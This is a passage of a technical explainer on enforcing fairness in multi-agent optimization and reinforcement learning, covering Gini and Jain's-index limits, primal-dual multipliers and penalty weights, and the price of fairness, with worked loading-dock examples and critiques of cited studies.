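| A, B and C take turns, D last | 240 | 0.15 | 0.5 | D, 96 hours |
| All four take turns | 258 | 0.029 | 0.87 | A, 69 hours |

Going from the first policy to the second improves both measures and leaves D exactly where it was. Only the last column reveals that.

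Checking the total guards against choosing an allocation that is more equal but worse for everyone. Matl and colleagues point out that the range favors the workloads (10, 9, 8, 7) over (5, 4, 2, 1), although every workload in the first list is heavier. The min-max ratio and the Gini coefficient also favor the first list. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), a study of learned controllers for network traffic, therefore judges its methods by both Jain's index and total throughput. The total is also defined when a system allocates nothing, while Jain's index is not.

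Averages over many test runs can hide unfair ones as well. Wang and Xie built a search for runs in which a trained team's Jain's index falls below a threshold. With the same number of runs, it found on average 221 per cent more such runs than the best alternative method. They add that a run can score well even if one agent contributed little, for example when a pursuer lags behind for most of a chase and catches up near the end.

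## How can a limit on inequality be imposed as a hard constraint?

With a hard constraint on inequality, the dock's designer still minimizes the total hours of waiting, but only among plans whose Gini coefficient is at most, say, 0.1, or whose min-max ratio is at least 0.5. This limit is fairly easy to impose when a program computes one allocation from known numbers. It is harder when a policy learns by trial and error, because the waiting times depend on chance and on thousands of network parameters.

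### Writing the limits as linear inequalities

Standard optimization software copes with very large problems when the objective and the constraints are linear, meaning sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. A limit on the Gini coefficient comes close to this in the form that Alabi and colleagues use, which has no division. With each pair of agents counted once, it is

Σᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ θ n Σᵢ xᵢ

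The remaining step is to remove the absolute values. For each pair, the designer adds a new unknown dᵢⱼ with two inequalities, dᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ − xⱼ and dᵢⱼ ≥ xⱼ − xᵢ, and replaces |xᵢ − xⱼ| with dᵢⱼ in the limit. The inequalities prevent dᵢⱼ from being smaller than the real gap, and a larger value only makes the limit harder to meet. The dock has six pairs, so it needs 12 of these inequalities, and a hundred agents would need 9,900.

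If the agents are interchangeable, sorting is much cheaper. The designer requires x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and adds one more inequality:

Σₖ (2k − n − 1) xₖ ≤ θ n Σₖ xₖ

Fixing the order of the agents in advance takes 100 inequalities for 100 agents. This works for a fleet of identical vans, because swapping two vans' routes changes nothing. It doesn't suit the dock, because it would rule out every plan in which D, with its heavier load, waits less than the others.

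The designer can limit the min-max ratio by adding two variables, a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the agents' costs. The constraints are L ≤ xᵢ ≤ U for every agent i, where xᵢ is that agent's cost, and L ≥ rU, where r is the lowest acceptable ratio. The smallest cost is then at least L and the largest is at most U, so the smallest is at least r times the largest. This takes two inequalities per agent plus one linking the bounds, or 201 for a hundred agents.

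Jain's index is at least τ when √(nτ) · √(Σxᵢ²) ≤ Σxᵢ. This constraint is convex, though not linear, and standard software can solve problems that include it.

Once the agents' contributions are fixed, quota per unit of contribution is linear in the quota, so the Gini limit takes the form above and the limit on Jain's index is also convex. Du and colleagues dropped both limits because they considered them non-convex. Speed may still be a reason to avoid them, since their simulations with 500 agents involve 124,750 pairs.

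Dropping the limits also changes the best solution. The remaining objective is the sum of each agent's contribution times its quota, which is maximized by filling the largest contributors' allowances first. If two agents contribute 3 units and 1 unit and four tokens are available, giving the first agent all four scores 12, while splitting them three to one scores 10. The rule Du and colleagues use splits them three to one, because it shares quota in proportion to contribution until an agent's allowance is full. The fairness of the allocation comes from this rule, which isn't the optimum of the simplified problem.

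### What a limit costs

A constraint only removes options, so it can't improve the best total. When a lower total is better, the price of fairness is the increase in the best total caused by the constraint, divided by the best total without it.

If the limit at the dock applies to average waits over many mornings, the controller can vary the order from one morning to the next. Each hour taken off D's average wait adds half an hour to the total, so the plan that meets the limit with the shortest total wait lets A, B and C take turns and moves D forward only as far as the limit requires.

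| Limit on the Gini coefficient | Average wait of D (hours) | Average wait of A, B and C (hours) | Total (hours) | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 7.15 | 4.43 | 20.43 | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 6.26 | 4.87 | 20.87 | 4.3% |
| 0 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 21.33 | 6.7% |

Bhadoriya, Deka and Sundar (2024), in *Equitable Routing*, put the same kind of limit on delivery routes. Several vehicles start from one depot, together visit every stop once, and return, and the program minimizes the total distance. Without a limit, one vehicle tends to make every stop, because sending out a second one never shortens the total. This happened in a test with four electric vehicles and 50 stops in a Seattle suburb. The vehicles are interchangeable, so the sorted form applies. The paper uses the corrected Gini coefficient, so a limit of 0.1 for four vehicles equals 0.075 on the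 plain coefficient.

The total distance never falls as the limit tightens. For a benchmark with 51 stops, nearly equal routes total 470 with three vehicles and 494 with four. The shortest single route through those stops has a long-established length of 426, so near-equality adds at most about 10 per cent to the total distance with three vehicles and 16 per cent with four.

Bhadoriya and colleagues also compared the Gini limit with the usual approach of minimizing the longest route. They first solved that problem, then used the Gini coefficient of the resulting routes as the limit while minimizing total distance. With 29 stops and five vehicles, total distance fell from 12,887 to 12,718, or 1.3 per cent. On another map with 29 stops and four vehicles, it fell from 2,254 to 2,223, but the longest route grew from 572 to 575, because the Gini limit does not cap the length of any single route.

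Problems with tighter limits generally take longer to solve. With 51 stops and five vehicles, the software took 32 seconds without a limit, 69 seconds with a limit of 0.9 and 707 seconds with a limit of 0.1. After an hour, it had not finished solving the problem of shortening the longest route.

### Equal on average or equal every time

A learned policy can produce different costs each time it runs, so the designer has to decide whether the limit applies to the costs of each run or to the expected costs. Suppose one of two agents must wait ten hours, and the policy chooses which one at random, with equal probability. The possible outcomes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), both have a Gini coefficient of 0.5, the maximum for two agents. The expected costs are 5 hours each, so their Gini coefficient is 0. The min-max ratio is 0 for both outcomes and 1 for the expected costs.

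The coin toss meets even the strictest limit on the inequality of expected costs, because those costs are equal. It violates any limit below 0.5 on each outcome's Gini coefficient or on the average of those coefficients. If every outcome meets a limit, the expected costs do too, because the set of acceptable cost vectors is convex. But the expected costs can meet a limit that individual outcomes violate.

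Repetition narrows the gap between the two versions. If the agents toss the coin 100 times and add up their waits, the Gini coefficient of the totals averages about 0.04. A limit on expected costs is therefore reasonable for trucks that return every morning. It is harder to defend when the policy runs once and the burden is large, although people accept lotteries for burdens that cannot be split.

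A limit can also apply at every step, or to totals over an episode, one complete run of the task, such as a morning at the dock. A limit at every step is often impossible to meet. If three agents share some tasks and one finishes the first task, the counts are (1, 0, 0) and Jain's index is 1/3, its minimum for three agents. A policy that completes tasks one at a time therefore can't keep the index above 0.85 from the start, even if the agents all end up with the same amount of work.

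### Training with a multiplier that adjusts itself

*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simulated hospital. Three agents with different skills must revive a patient by fetching a board, placing it under the patient, compressing the chest, fetching a breathing mask and giving breaths. All three receive the same reward, which counts completed steps. Each agent's workload is the number of tasks it has completed, and the designer sets a target τ for Jain's index of the workloads. Workloads of 3, 2 and 1 give an index of 0.857, which just meets a target of 0.85.

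Because limiting inequality at every step is impractical, the method limits its discounted sum over the episode, in which later steps count for less. It enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a fairness weight that training adjusts until the constraint holds. Once the problem is solved, λ is the rate at which the objective improves as the limit loosens slightly. At the dock, with the Gini coefficient of average waits limited to 0.10, λ is about 8.7 hours per unit of the coefficient. Loosening the limit to 0.11 would save about five minutes of total waiting per morning.

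Nobody knows the right multiplier before training, so the method searches for it together with the policy. This is called primal-dual training. The multiplier starts at 0, and the following steps repeat:

1. The agents improve their policy with the multiplier held fixed. Their reward is the task reward minus λ(τ − J), where J is Jain's index of their workloads.
2. The program runs the new policy for several episodes and estimates the violation, which is the discounted sum of τ − J, averaged over the episodes. A positive result means that the workloads are too unequal.
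3. The program adds 0.01 times the violation to λ. The multiplier rises if the workloads are too unequal and falls if they are more equal than required.
4. The program keeps λ between 0 and a cap of 20.

For example, suppose the target is 0.75 and the index stays at 0.35 throughout a 50-step episode. The undiscounted violation is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so λ rises by 0.2. If the index later stays at 0.95, the violation is −10 and λ falls by 0.1. If λ settles somewhere between 0 and the cap, the violation must average about zero, so the policy just meets the limit. If the limit is easy to meet, λ drops to 0 and the agents train on the task reward alone.

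The theory guarantees that such a balance exists when the objective and the constraint are convex in the policy's parameters and at least one policy stays strictly within the limit. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Ekpo and colleagues trained each version five times, for 1.25 million steps each, and compared it with the same learning method using fixed fairness weights.

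| Version | Final weight or multiplier | Task success | Jain's index at the end of an episode | Episodes that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0 | 0 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | n/a |
| Fixed weight 10 | 10 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | n/a |
| Fixed weight 30 | 30 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | n/a |
| Target 0.55 | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Target 0.65 | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
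| Target 0.75 | 7.4 ± 7.6 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Target 0.85 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |

All four adaptive versions shared the work more evenly than the fixed weights did. Balance did little harm to performance here either, since every version with a fairness term completed the task more often than the version without one.

### Two oddities in the results

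With the target of 0.85, the multiplier ended at its cap of 20 in all five runs. If the limit held comfortably, as the last column suggests, the multiplier should have stopped rising. The discounted sum may explain why it reached the cap. Every episode starts with unequal counts whatever the policy does, and discounting gives those early steps the most weight. The estimated violation could therefore stay positive even for a policy that ends each episode balanced, which would push the multiplier up to the cap. While the multiplier stays there, the agents train with a fixed weight of 20.

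The comparison with the fixed weights is therefore puzzling, because an adaptive weight capped at 20 reached an index of 0.93, while a fixed weight of 30 reached only 0.47. Once λ is at its cap, the −λτ term in the adaptive reward is the same at every step, so the only incentive for balance is 20 times the index. A fixed weight of 30 in the same formula should give a stronger incentive. Either the fixed-weight versions used a different penalty, or the agents benefited from starting with a small weight that grew. The experiment doesn't show which.

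The average index is also sometimes below the target, which is odd because nearly all episodes supposedly met it. If 99 per cent of episodes have an index of at least 0.75 and the rest have the minimum of 1/3, the average is at least 0.746, but the average in the table is 0.67. The two columns can't describe the same episodes and the same index.

The spread for the target of 0.85 raises the same doubt. If the ± figure is a standard deviation over the five runs, as it is in the paper's training curves, at least one run must have had an index of about 0.7 or lower, since no run can exceed 1. Such a run couldn't have met that target in nearly every episode. The higher average index for the strictest target is good evidence that the method shares the work better, but the satisfaction rates don't show that it enforces the chosen limit.

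### Tracking who bears the inequality

Jain's index and the Gini coefficient don't show which agents are badly off. *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, a paper by Nguyen, Pham and colleagues from a 2026 conference on autonomous agents, addresses this with a tolerance band around the mean. An agent's excess is its distance from the nearest edge of the band, or zero if it is inside. At the dock, a band of 20 per cent covers waits from 4 to 6 hours. A and D, which wait 2 and 8 hours, each have an excess of 2 hours, and B and C have none.

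The measure, 2 hours here, is the amount of excess that would have to move between agents for all of them to have the same excess. Primal-dual training then keeps the measure's expected value within a budget, updating the multiplier every few episodes. In versions where each agent learns separately, only agents outside the band receive the penalty, so the learning signal does show which agents those are.

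The measure has a serious flaw, because it compares the excesses with one another and not with zero. If four agents receive 0, 0, 10 and 10, all four are equally far from the mean of 5, so the score is 0, the best possible. Two agents always score 0, however unequal their shares. Nguyen and colleagues state that moving some of the outcome from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never raises the measure, but moving 1 from an agent with 10 to an agent with 0, which gives (0, 1, 9, 10), raises it from 0 to 1. The same transfer lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.475. A designer who wants a tolerance band could instead limit the total excess, which is zero only when everyone is inside the band.

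The experiments have mixed results. In one, four agents compete for a single server, so an even split at full use would give each a share of 0.25. Adding the constraint to COMA, an existing training method, cut the measure from 17.6 to 10.5 and the largest share from 0.83 to 0.61, while server use fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. But the smallest share rose only from 0.00 to 0.03.

Adding the constraint to another method, WQMIX, had the opposite effect. The original agents used the server 35 per cent of the time and shared it fairly evenly. With the constraint, use rose to 78 per cent, but measured inequality rose from 0.05 to 9.08 and the smallest share fell from 0.06 to 0.03. The constraint is supposed to have no effect when inequality is within budget, so the gain in server use is hard to attribute to it.

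Nguyen and colleagues also tested caps on the multiplier from 2 to 20. Small caps left the measure high and the worst-off agent with little. Raising the cap helped up to about 12 to 15 and made little difference after that. The total hardly depended on the cap. This suggests checking any primal-dual method by raising the cap and seeing whether the result changes.

### When no allocation meets the limit

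Optimization software reports a problem as infeasible when no solution satisfies all its constraints. On a single morning at the dock, no order of the trucks gives a Gini coefficient below 0.25, so a limit of 0.2 is infeasible. Bhadoriya and colleagues show that each of their routing problems has a lowest achievable limit. A designer can find this limit by repeatedly trying the value halfway between the lowest limit known to work and the highest known to fail.

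Training does not report when a limit is impossible to meet. If no policy meets the limit, the estimated violation stays positive and the multiplier keeps rising. If the multiplier is capped, training continues with a fixed penalty weight and the limit remains broken. If it is not capped, the penalty eventually outweighs the task reward, and the agents learn little except how to reduce inequality. A multiplier that rises throughout training or stays at its cap may therefore mean that no policy can meet the limit.

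Sometimes a system can meet a limit on inequality only by performing worse. If the dock's crew is allowed to start late, a 75-minute delay makes the waits 3.25, 5.25, 7.25 and 9.25 hours. The Gini coefficient is then exactly 0.2, but the firms wait 25 hours in total instead of 20.

*Fairness as an Investment* (Chen and Xu, 2026) studies this problem in virtual power plants, where a company pays households to supply energy from home batteries and other devices when the grid needs it. A company that only wants profit calls on the cheapest households first. The fairness limit caps the gap between the households that supply the most and the least at a set fraction of the gap under the profit-only plan. A plan that calls on no households also meets the limit, because its gap is zero.

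Suppose the grid needs 20 units, two cheap households can supply up to 10 each, and a more expensive one can supply up to 2. The profit-only plan is (10, 10, 0), with a gap of 10 between the largest and smallest supply. If the limit allows a gap of 2, the third household supplies 2, the others can supply at most 4 each, and the total drops to 10.

Chen and Xu fix this with slack, a penalized amount by which the program may exceed the limit. They also require the total supply to match that of the profit-only plan. In the example, the plan becomes (9, 9, 2), with a gap of 7 and slack of 5. They prove that, starting from the same conditions, the slack version earns at least as much profit in every period as the strict one, and more whenever the strict limit would reduce the total supply.

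Chen and Xu simulated 257 households over 225 events, using data from a Norwegian field experiment. As the limit tightened, the Gini coefficient of total supply fell from 0.36–0.38 to about 0.25. The slack and strict versions had almost the same Gini coefficient, but the slack version earned substantially more. Moderate limits raised long-run profit above the profit-only plan's, because Chen and Xu assumed that households that take part become more willing to supply energy later. Very tight limits lowered profit again. The profit figures depend heavily on prices, which they multiplied by about 40 so that every household was worth paying.

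How strictly the slack version limits inequality depends on the penalty for using slack. Chen and Xu set this penalty to at least the difference in cost per unit between the most expensive and cheapest households to supply, reasoning that one unit of slack lets the company move one unit of supply to a cheaper household. But if there are a hundred cheap households and a hundred expensive ones, widening the gap by one unit lets the company move 50 units. At the minimum penalty, the company would then benefit from using slack even when the strict limit doesn't reduce the total.

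## What changes when inequality is penalised instead of limited?

Instead of ruling out plans whose Gini coefficient exceeds 0.1, the dock's designer can add a penalty to the objective that grows with the coefficient. The program then picks the plan with the lowest total. In some problems, a suitable penalty weight gives exactly the same plan as a limit. In others, no weight does, and as the weight increases, the program jumps from a very unequal plan to a perfectly equal one.

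### Two ways to write the penalty

The simplest form adds the Gini coefficient to the total cost:

minimize Σᵢ xᵢ + w · G(x)

Here w is the fairness weight, which is in hours because total waiting is in hours and G has no unit. With w = 10 hours, the dock's usual morning (20 hours of waiting, G = 0.25) scores 22.5 hours. At this weight, the designer would accept one extra hour of waiting to lower G by 0.1.

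Kumar and Yeoh use a blend instead:

maximize (1 − β) · U + β · F

U is the total benefit, F is a fairness measure on which higher is fairer, and β runs from 0 to 1. For costs, U is minus the total and F can be minus the Gini coefficient. Dividing by 1 − β turns the blend into the additive form with w = β/(1 − β), so both forms can select the same plans. The blend is easier to misread, because a β of 0.5 looks like an even split when it means w = 1 hour. At the dock, that weight makes removing all the inequality worth 15 minutes of waiting.

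### When a weight gives the same answer as a limit

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, restate a classical result for convex problems. If the limit on inequality has a Lagrange multiplier at the best solution, that solution also minimises the penalised objective with the multiplier as the penalty weight. The multiplier measures how quickly the original objective worsens as the limit tightens. With this weight, the added penalty cancels the gain from any small move toward more inequality, and the reduction in penalty from any small move toward less never exceeds the resulting loss. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

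The dock's average waits work this way. The trade-off between the Gini coefficient and the total is convex here, although the coefficient itself isn't. If the controller adds t hours to the 20-hour total by moving D forward, the coefficient is (12 − 9t)/(80 + 4t), which falls more slowly as t grows. With a penalty weight of w, the penalised objective is lowest where w = (80 + 4t)²/768.

| Limit on the Gini coefficient | Weight that gives the same plan (hours) | Total (hours) |
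|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | any up to 8.33 | 20.00 |
| 0.10 | 8.69 | 20.43 |
| 0.05 | 9.07 | 20.87 |
| 0 | 9.48 or more | 21.33 |

Every limit on inequality has a matching penalty weight, but that weight is hard to set accurately. If a designer wants a Gini coefficient of 0.10, a weight 10 per cent too low leaves it at 0.15, and a weight 10 per cent too high produces complete equality.

In other convex problems, a penalty changes the solution more gradually. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) assigned simulated students to schools to minimise total distance, with privileged students living nearer to the elite schools. It penalised the squared difference between the actual and desired shares of each student group at each type of school. As the penalty weight rose, the assignment moved smoothly from the plan with the lowest total distance,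 which missed the targets by a wide margin, toward the plan that met them exactly with a greater total distance.

### An outcome that no weight selects

Suppose a system with two agents has only three possible outcomes, and the designer wants a Gini coefficient of at most 0.25.

| Costs | Total | Gini coefficient | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 15 | Score at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 10 | 0.4 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
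| (4, 10) | 14 | 0.214 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| (8, 8) | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The limit rules out (1, 9), and (4, 10) has a lower total than (8, 8), so the limit selects (4, 10). With a penalty, (4, 10) beats (1, 9) only if the weight is above 21.5 and beats (8, 8) only if the weight is below 9.3, so no weight selects it. The penalty selects (1, 9) at any weight below 15 and (8, 8) at any weight above 15.

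Plotting total cost against the Gini coefficient shows why the jump occurs. The straight line from (1, 9) to (8, 8) passes through a coefficient of 0.133 at a total of 14, and (4, 10) lies above that line, at 0.214. A weighted sum can only select points on the lower edge of the graph's convex outline, so no weight selects (4, 10). The same problem can occur when the options are continuous. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. The best solution lies inside the range, but every weight below 1 selects one end and every weight above 1 selects the other. To find out whether a problem has this flaw, a designer would have to know the trade-off near the limit, which requires solving the constrained problem first.

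Learned policies can run into the same flaw. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step at the base and w points per step in either region. If w is below 1, it returns to base after every step in a region, which leaves only half its time for the two regions together. If w is above 1, it stays in one region forever. If w is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward doesn't favour the coin toss over any other policy.

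Adjusting the multiplier automatically, as in primal-dual training, doesn't make the system settle on the missing outcome either. In the three-outcome example, the multiplier would rise whenever the system chose (1, 9) and fall whenever it chose (8, 8), so it would hover around 15. If the limit of 0.25 applied to the average Gini coefficient, the system would end up choosing (1, 9) five times out of eight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this switching deliberately. Their policy takes the current multipliers as an input, and the multipliers keep adjusting while the system runs after training. They prove that the robot's long-run time shares then meet the requirements and that its time at the base is close to the best possible, although no fixed multipliers achieve this.

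Lotteries can also restore the match between weight and limit. If the limit applies to expected costs, the best plan picks (8, 8) with probability 3/11 and (1, 9) otherwise. Its expected total is 11.6, well below 14, and a weight of 12.7 on the Gini coefficient of the expected costs gives the same plan. But in eight runs out of eleven on average, one agent still bears nine times the other's cost.

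### Charging only for the excess

Another solution is to penalise only inequality above the limit. In the three-outcome example, the objective becomes the total plus w times the amount by which G exceeds 0.25. The outcome (1, 9) then scores 10 + 0.15w, while (4, 10) scores 14 and (8, 8) scores 16 at any weight. When w is above 26.7, (4, 10) has the lowest score and is selected, so the designer only needs a large enough weight. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

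*Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (Zhu, Wu and Zheng, 2026) compares a limit with a penalty for falling short of it when a decision-maker has to choose one treatment for everybody. In its example, treatment A gives two equally large groups benefits of 1 and 1, while treatment C gives them 4 and −1. C has the higher average, 1.5 against 1, but it breaks a rule that no group may fall below 0. With a penalty of γ per unit of shortfall, C's score is 1.5 − 0.5γ, so A scores higher whenever γ is above 1. As γ grows without bound, the penalised choice approaches the choice under the hard rule.

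The two versions differ when no policy meets the fairness rule. Zhu and colleagues' constrained method reports that no acceptable policy exists. The penalised method always returns a policy, however badly it treats the worst-off group, so someone has to check whether it meets the rule.

### Guarantees, tuning and units

Anyone can check whether a policy meets a limit of 0.1 on the Gini coefficient, but a penalty weight of 8.69 hours does not indicate how unequal the result will be. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability, because a developer can relax a fairness requirement by lowering the weight and present the change as routine tuning. The developer can still measure and publish the coefficient afterwards, but there is no promised level to compare it with. However, a policy that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

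Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty weights take a lot of computation to tune. They replicated an experiment that aimed to remove half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a weight that came within one percentage point of this target took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. A method that adjusts the multiplier during training can do it in one run. This method still requires choosing the size of the multiplier's steps, but in a second test it hit the target for a wide range of step sizes, whereas none of the fixed weights tried did.

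Searching for a weight by trial works because raising the weight never makes the chosen plan more unequal, provided the program finds the true optimum each time. Suppose the program picks plan P at one weight and plan Q at a higher one. P scores at least as well as Q at the lower weight, and Q scores at least as well as P at the higher one. Adding the two inequalities cancels the totals and shows that Q's coefficient is no higher than P's. In the three-outcome example, however, the search would keep closing in on a weight of 15 without ever finding an outcome with a coefficient near 0.25.

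The right weight also depends on the units and size of the problem. If the designer counts waits in minutes instead of hours, the weight must be 60 times larger to have the same effect. If the designer adds up twelve mornings instead of one, the total grows about twelvefold while the coefficient stays the same, so the old weight has one-twelfth of the effect. A limit of 0.1 needs no adjustment in either case. The argument for limits applies to requirements that a system must meet. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a preference better, as at a dock whose firms would like fairer waits but would accept only so much extra waiting to get them.

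### GIFF: adding a fairness term without retraining

Kumar and Yeoh's method, GIFF, changes the action values that agents send to the central arbitrator, without changing how the agents are trained. For each action an agent could take, GIFF calculates how much the fairness measure would change if only that agent acted, then combines this change with the agent's own estimate of the action's value, using a weight β. A correction term lowers an action's value if giving the same resource to other agents would improve fairness more.

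Kumar and Yeoh tested it with the Gini coefficient on records of 13,940 households that had sought help with homelessness. The system assigned each household to one of four kinds of help, such as emergency shelter or rapid re-housing, with the number of places fixed at historical levels. The cost was the estimated probability that the household would become homeless again. They ran the test 38 times, each time grouping the households by a different feature, such as race or family size, and measuring the Gini coefficient of the groups' average probabilities. In each run they tried a range of values of β.

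GIFF reached a 60 per cent cut in the Gini coefficient for 90 per cent of the features, compared with the plan that ignored fairness. A rival method adapted from ride-sharing was less reliable, and in its worst cases its cut was more than 40 percentage points smaller than GIFF's. The 38 runs are not independent tests, because they all use the same households. Each run also equalises the groups for only one feature, so a plan that is fair by family size may be unfair by race.

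Kumar and Yeoh prove that raising β never lowers the sum of the agents' separate fairness gains within one round of decisions. For several fairness measures, they also prove that the true gain is at least as large as this sum, but this can fail for the Gini coefficient. Suppose two agents have benefits of 1 and 5, and each gains 4. Taken separately, the first agent's gain lowers the coefficient by 0.333 and the second's raises it by 0.067, a net improvement of 0.267. The actual improvement, from (1, 5) to (5, 9), is only 0.190.

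A poorly chosen fairness term can increase inequality. In a simulation of 1,000 taxis in Manhattan, Kumar and Yeoh tested a version of the ride-sharing method that gave bonuses for fairer assignments but no penalties for unfair ones. As the fairness weight rose, trips eventually became less evenly spread among drivers than with no fairness term.

### Fair-PPO: a penalty on the gap between groups

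*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fair-PPO, which adds a penalty to PPO, a widely used training method that keeps each change to the policy small. The penalty applies to the gap in average reward between two groups, one of which has a disadvantage such as slower movement. One part covers the gap in the last episode, and the other covers the predicted future gap. Each part has its own weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, giving 25 combinations.

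Rewards can be unequal between agents even when groups have equal averages. If one group's members receive 0 and 10 and the other's receive 5 and 5, both groups average 5, but the Gini coefficient across all four agents is 0.375. La Malfa and colleagues therefore checked the coefficient after training in one of their two simulations, a game in which agents grow and eat berries. They report that Fair-PPO narrowed the gap between fast and slow agents without making rewards more unequal overall. FEN, an earlier method in which a controller switches between efficient and fair behavior, had the smallest gap between groups but a much worse Gini coefficient and low rewards, because its agents ate the berries faster than the bushes could recover.

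The other simulation is of a hospital that receives 300 patients a day, some of whom need an escort to move around. Three learning programs send out escorts, choose wards and reassign doctors. The penalty applies to the gap in rewards between patients with and without impaired mobility.

| Method | Weights (past gap, predicted gap) | Patients treated per day | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0, 0 | 105.92 | 6.83 |
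| Fair-PPO | 0.25, 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO | 0.25, 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO | 0.5, 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | n/a | 240.03 | 9.10 |
| FEN | n/a | 223.17 | 11.76 |

One setting of the weights made the gap slightly larger than with no penalty, and another narrowed it by 3 per cent with almost no drop in patients treated. The third narrowed it by 22 per cent, but the hospital treated 35 per cent fewer patients. It is hard to say how much of that drop the penalty caused, because in a separate comparison by patient priority, La Malfa and colleagues report that plain PPO treated 63.85 patients a day, fewer than any setting in the table.

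Fair-PPO's small gap is also less impressive next to SOTO, which trains each program partly on its own reward and partly on a measure of collective welfare. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as any version of PPO. The reward gap is an absolute measure, so it tends to shrink when the hospital does less for everybody. Dividing the gap by the number of patients treated is crude, but it gives 0.038 for SOTO, 0.064 for PPO and 0.077 for the strictest version of Fair-PPO, which reverses the ranking.

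### An auction with a fairness target

In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) trained a neural network to auction take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport. Four airlines bid for four slots, sold in pairs or as a full set. The network sets each airline's payment and its chance of winning each package. An airline's benefit is its surplus, the value of what it wins minus what it pays. Pham and colleagues estimated the values from data on fares, seats and operating costs, and generated 80,000 sets of bids for training and 20,000 for testing.

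The penalty is the squared distance between Jain's index of the airlines' surpluses and a chosen target. Its weight rises when the index is below the target and falls when it is above, but always stays between 0.1 and 5, so the network is not guaranteed to reach the target. Squaring the distance also weakens the penalty as the index approaches the target, which may be why the network usually stopped slightly short, reaching 0.48 for a target of 0.50 and 0.86 for 0.875.

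The experiment was run twice, once to maximize welfare (the total value of the slots to the airlines that win them) and once to maximize the seller's revenue. In the table, the airlines' total surplus is welfare minus revenue.

| Target for Jain's index | Welfare, when maximized | Gini coefficient | Revenue, when maximized | Airlines' total surplus | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $813,929 | 0.75 | $396,103 | $27,610 | 0.75 |
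| 0.50 | $779,292 | 0.54 | $382,777 | $7 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | $720,709 | 0.33 | $380,960 | $514 | 0.27 |
| 0.875 | $692,753 | 0.22 | $379,054 | $259 | 0.17 |

At the lowest target, one airline gets all the surplus. In the first experiment, raising the target from there to 0.50 reduced welfare by only 4 per cent, but raising it to the highest target reduced welfare by 14.9 per cent, so most of the loss came from the last steps toward equality.

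In the second experiment, the same change reduced revenue by only 4.3 per cent, which Pham and colleagues call a modest price. But the airlines' combined surplus fell from $27,610 to $259, or about $65 each, and welfare fell by 10.5 per cent. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient don't depend on scale, so the auction could score well on fairness by leaving every airline with almost nothing.

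## Why can training end with everyone equally badly off?

The airport auction divided the airlines' surplus more evenly but shrank it to almost nothing. Trivial equalisation is the extreme case, in which a system reaches equality by making agents equally badly off or by allocating nothing. Both the Gini coefficient and the min-max ratio improve when the lowest costs rise, and raising a cost is usually easier than lowering one. Any controller can keep a truck waiting, but unloading D's truck sooner takes a better plan, which may not exist.

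### Which way the gradient points

Most learning systems improve by gradient descent. They work out how fast the objective changes as each number in it rises (this list of rates is the gradient), then move every number a little in the direction that lowers the objective. For costs in order from lowest to highest, with total T, the sorted formula for the Gini coefficient gives

∂G/∂x₍ₖ₎ = ((2k − n − 1)/n − G) / T

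For the min-max ratio, the rate is 1/max for the smallest cost, −min/max² for the largest and zero for the rest. At the dock, where n = 4, T = 20 and G = 0.25, the rates are:

| Firm | Wait (hours) | Change in Gini coefficient per extra hour | Change in min-max ratio per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.05 | +0.125 |
| B | 4 | −0.025 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | +0.025 | −0.031 |

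Descent on the Gini coefficient pushes A's wait up twice as hard as it pushes D's wait down. Adding an hour to A's wait or taking an hour off D's cuts the sum of the gaps from 20 to 17. But the coefficient also divides by the total wait, which rises to 21 in the first case and falls to 19 in the second. The coefficient therefore falls to 0.202 if A waits longer, but only to 0.224 if D waits less.

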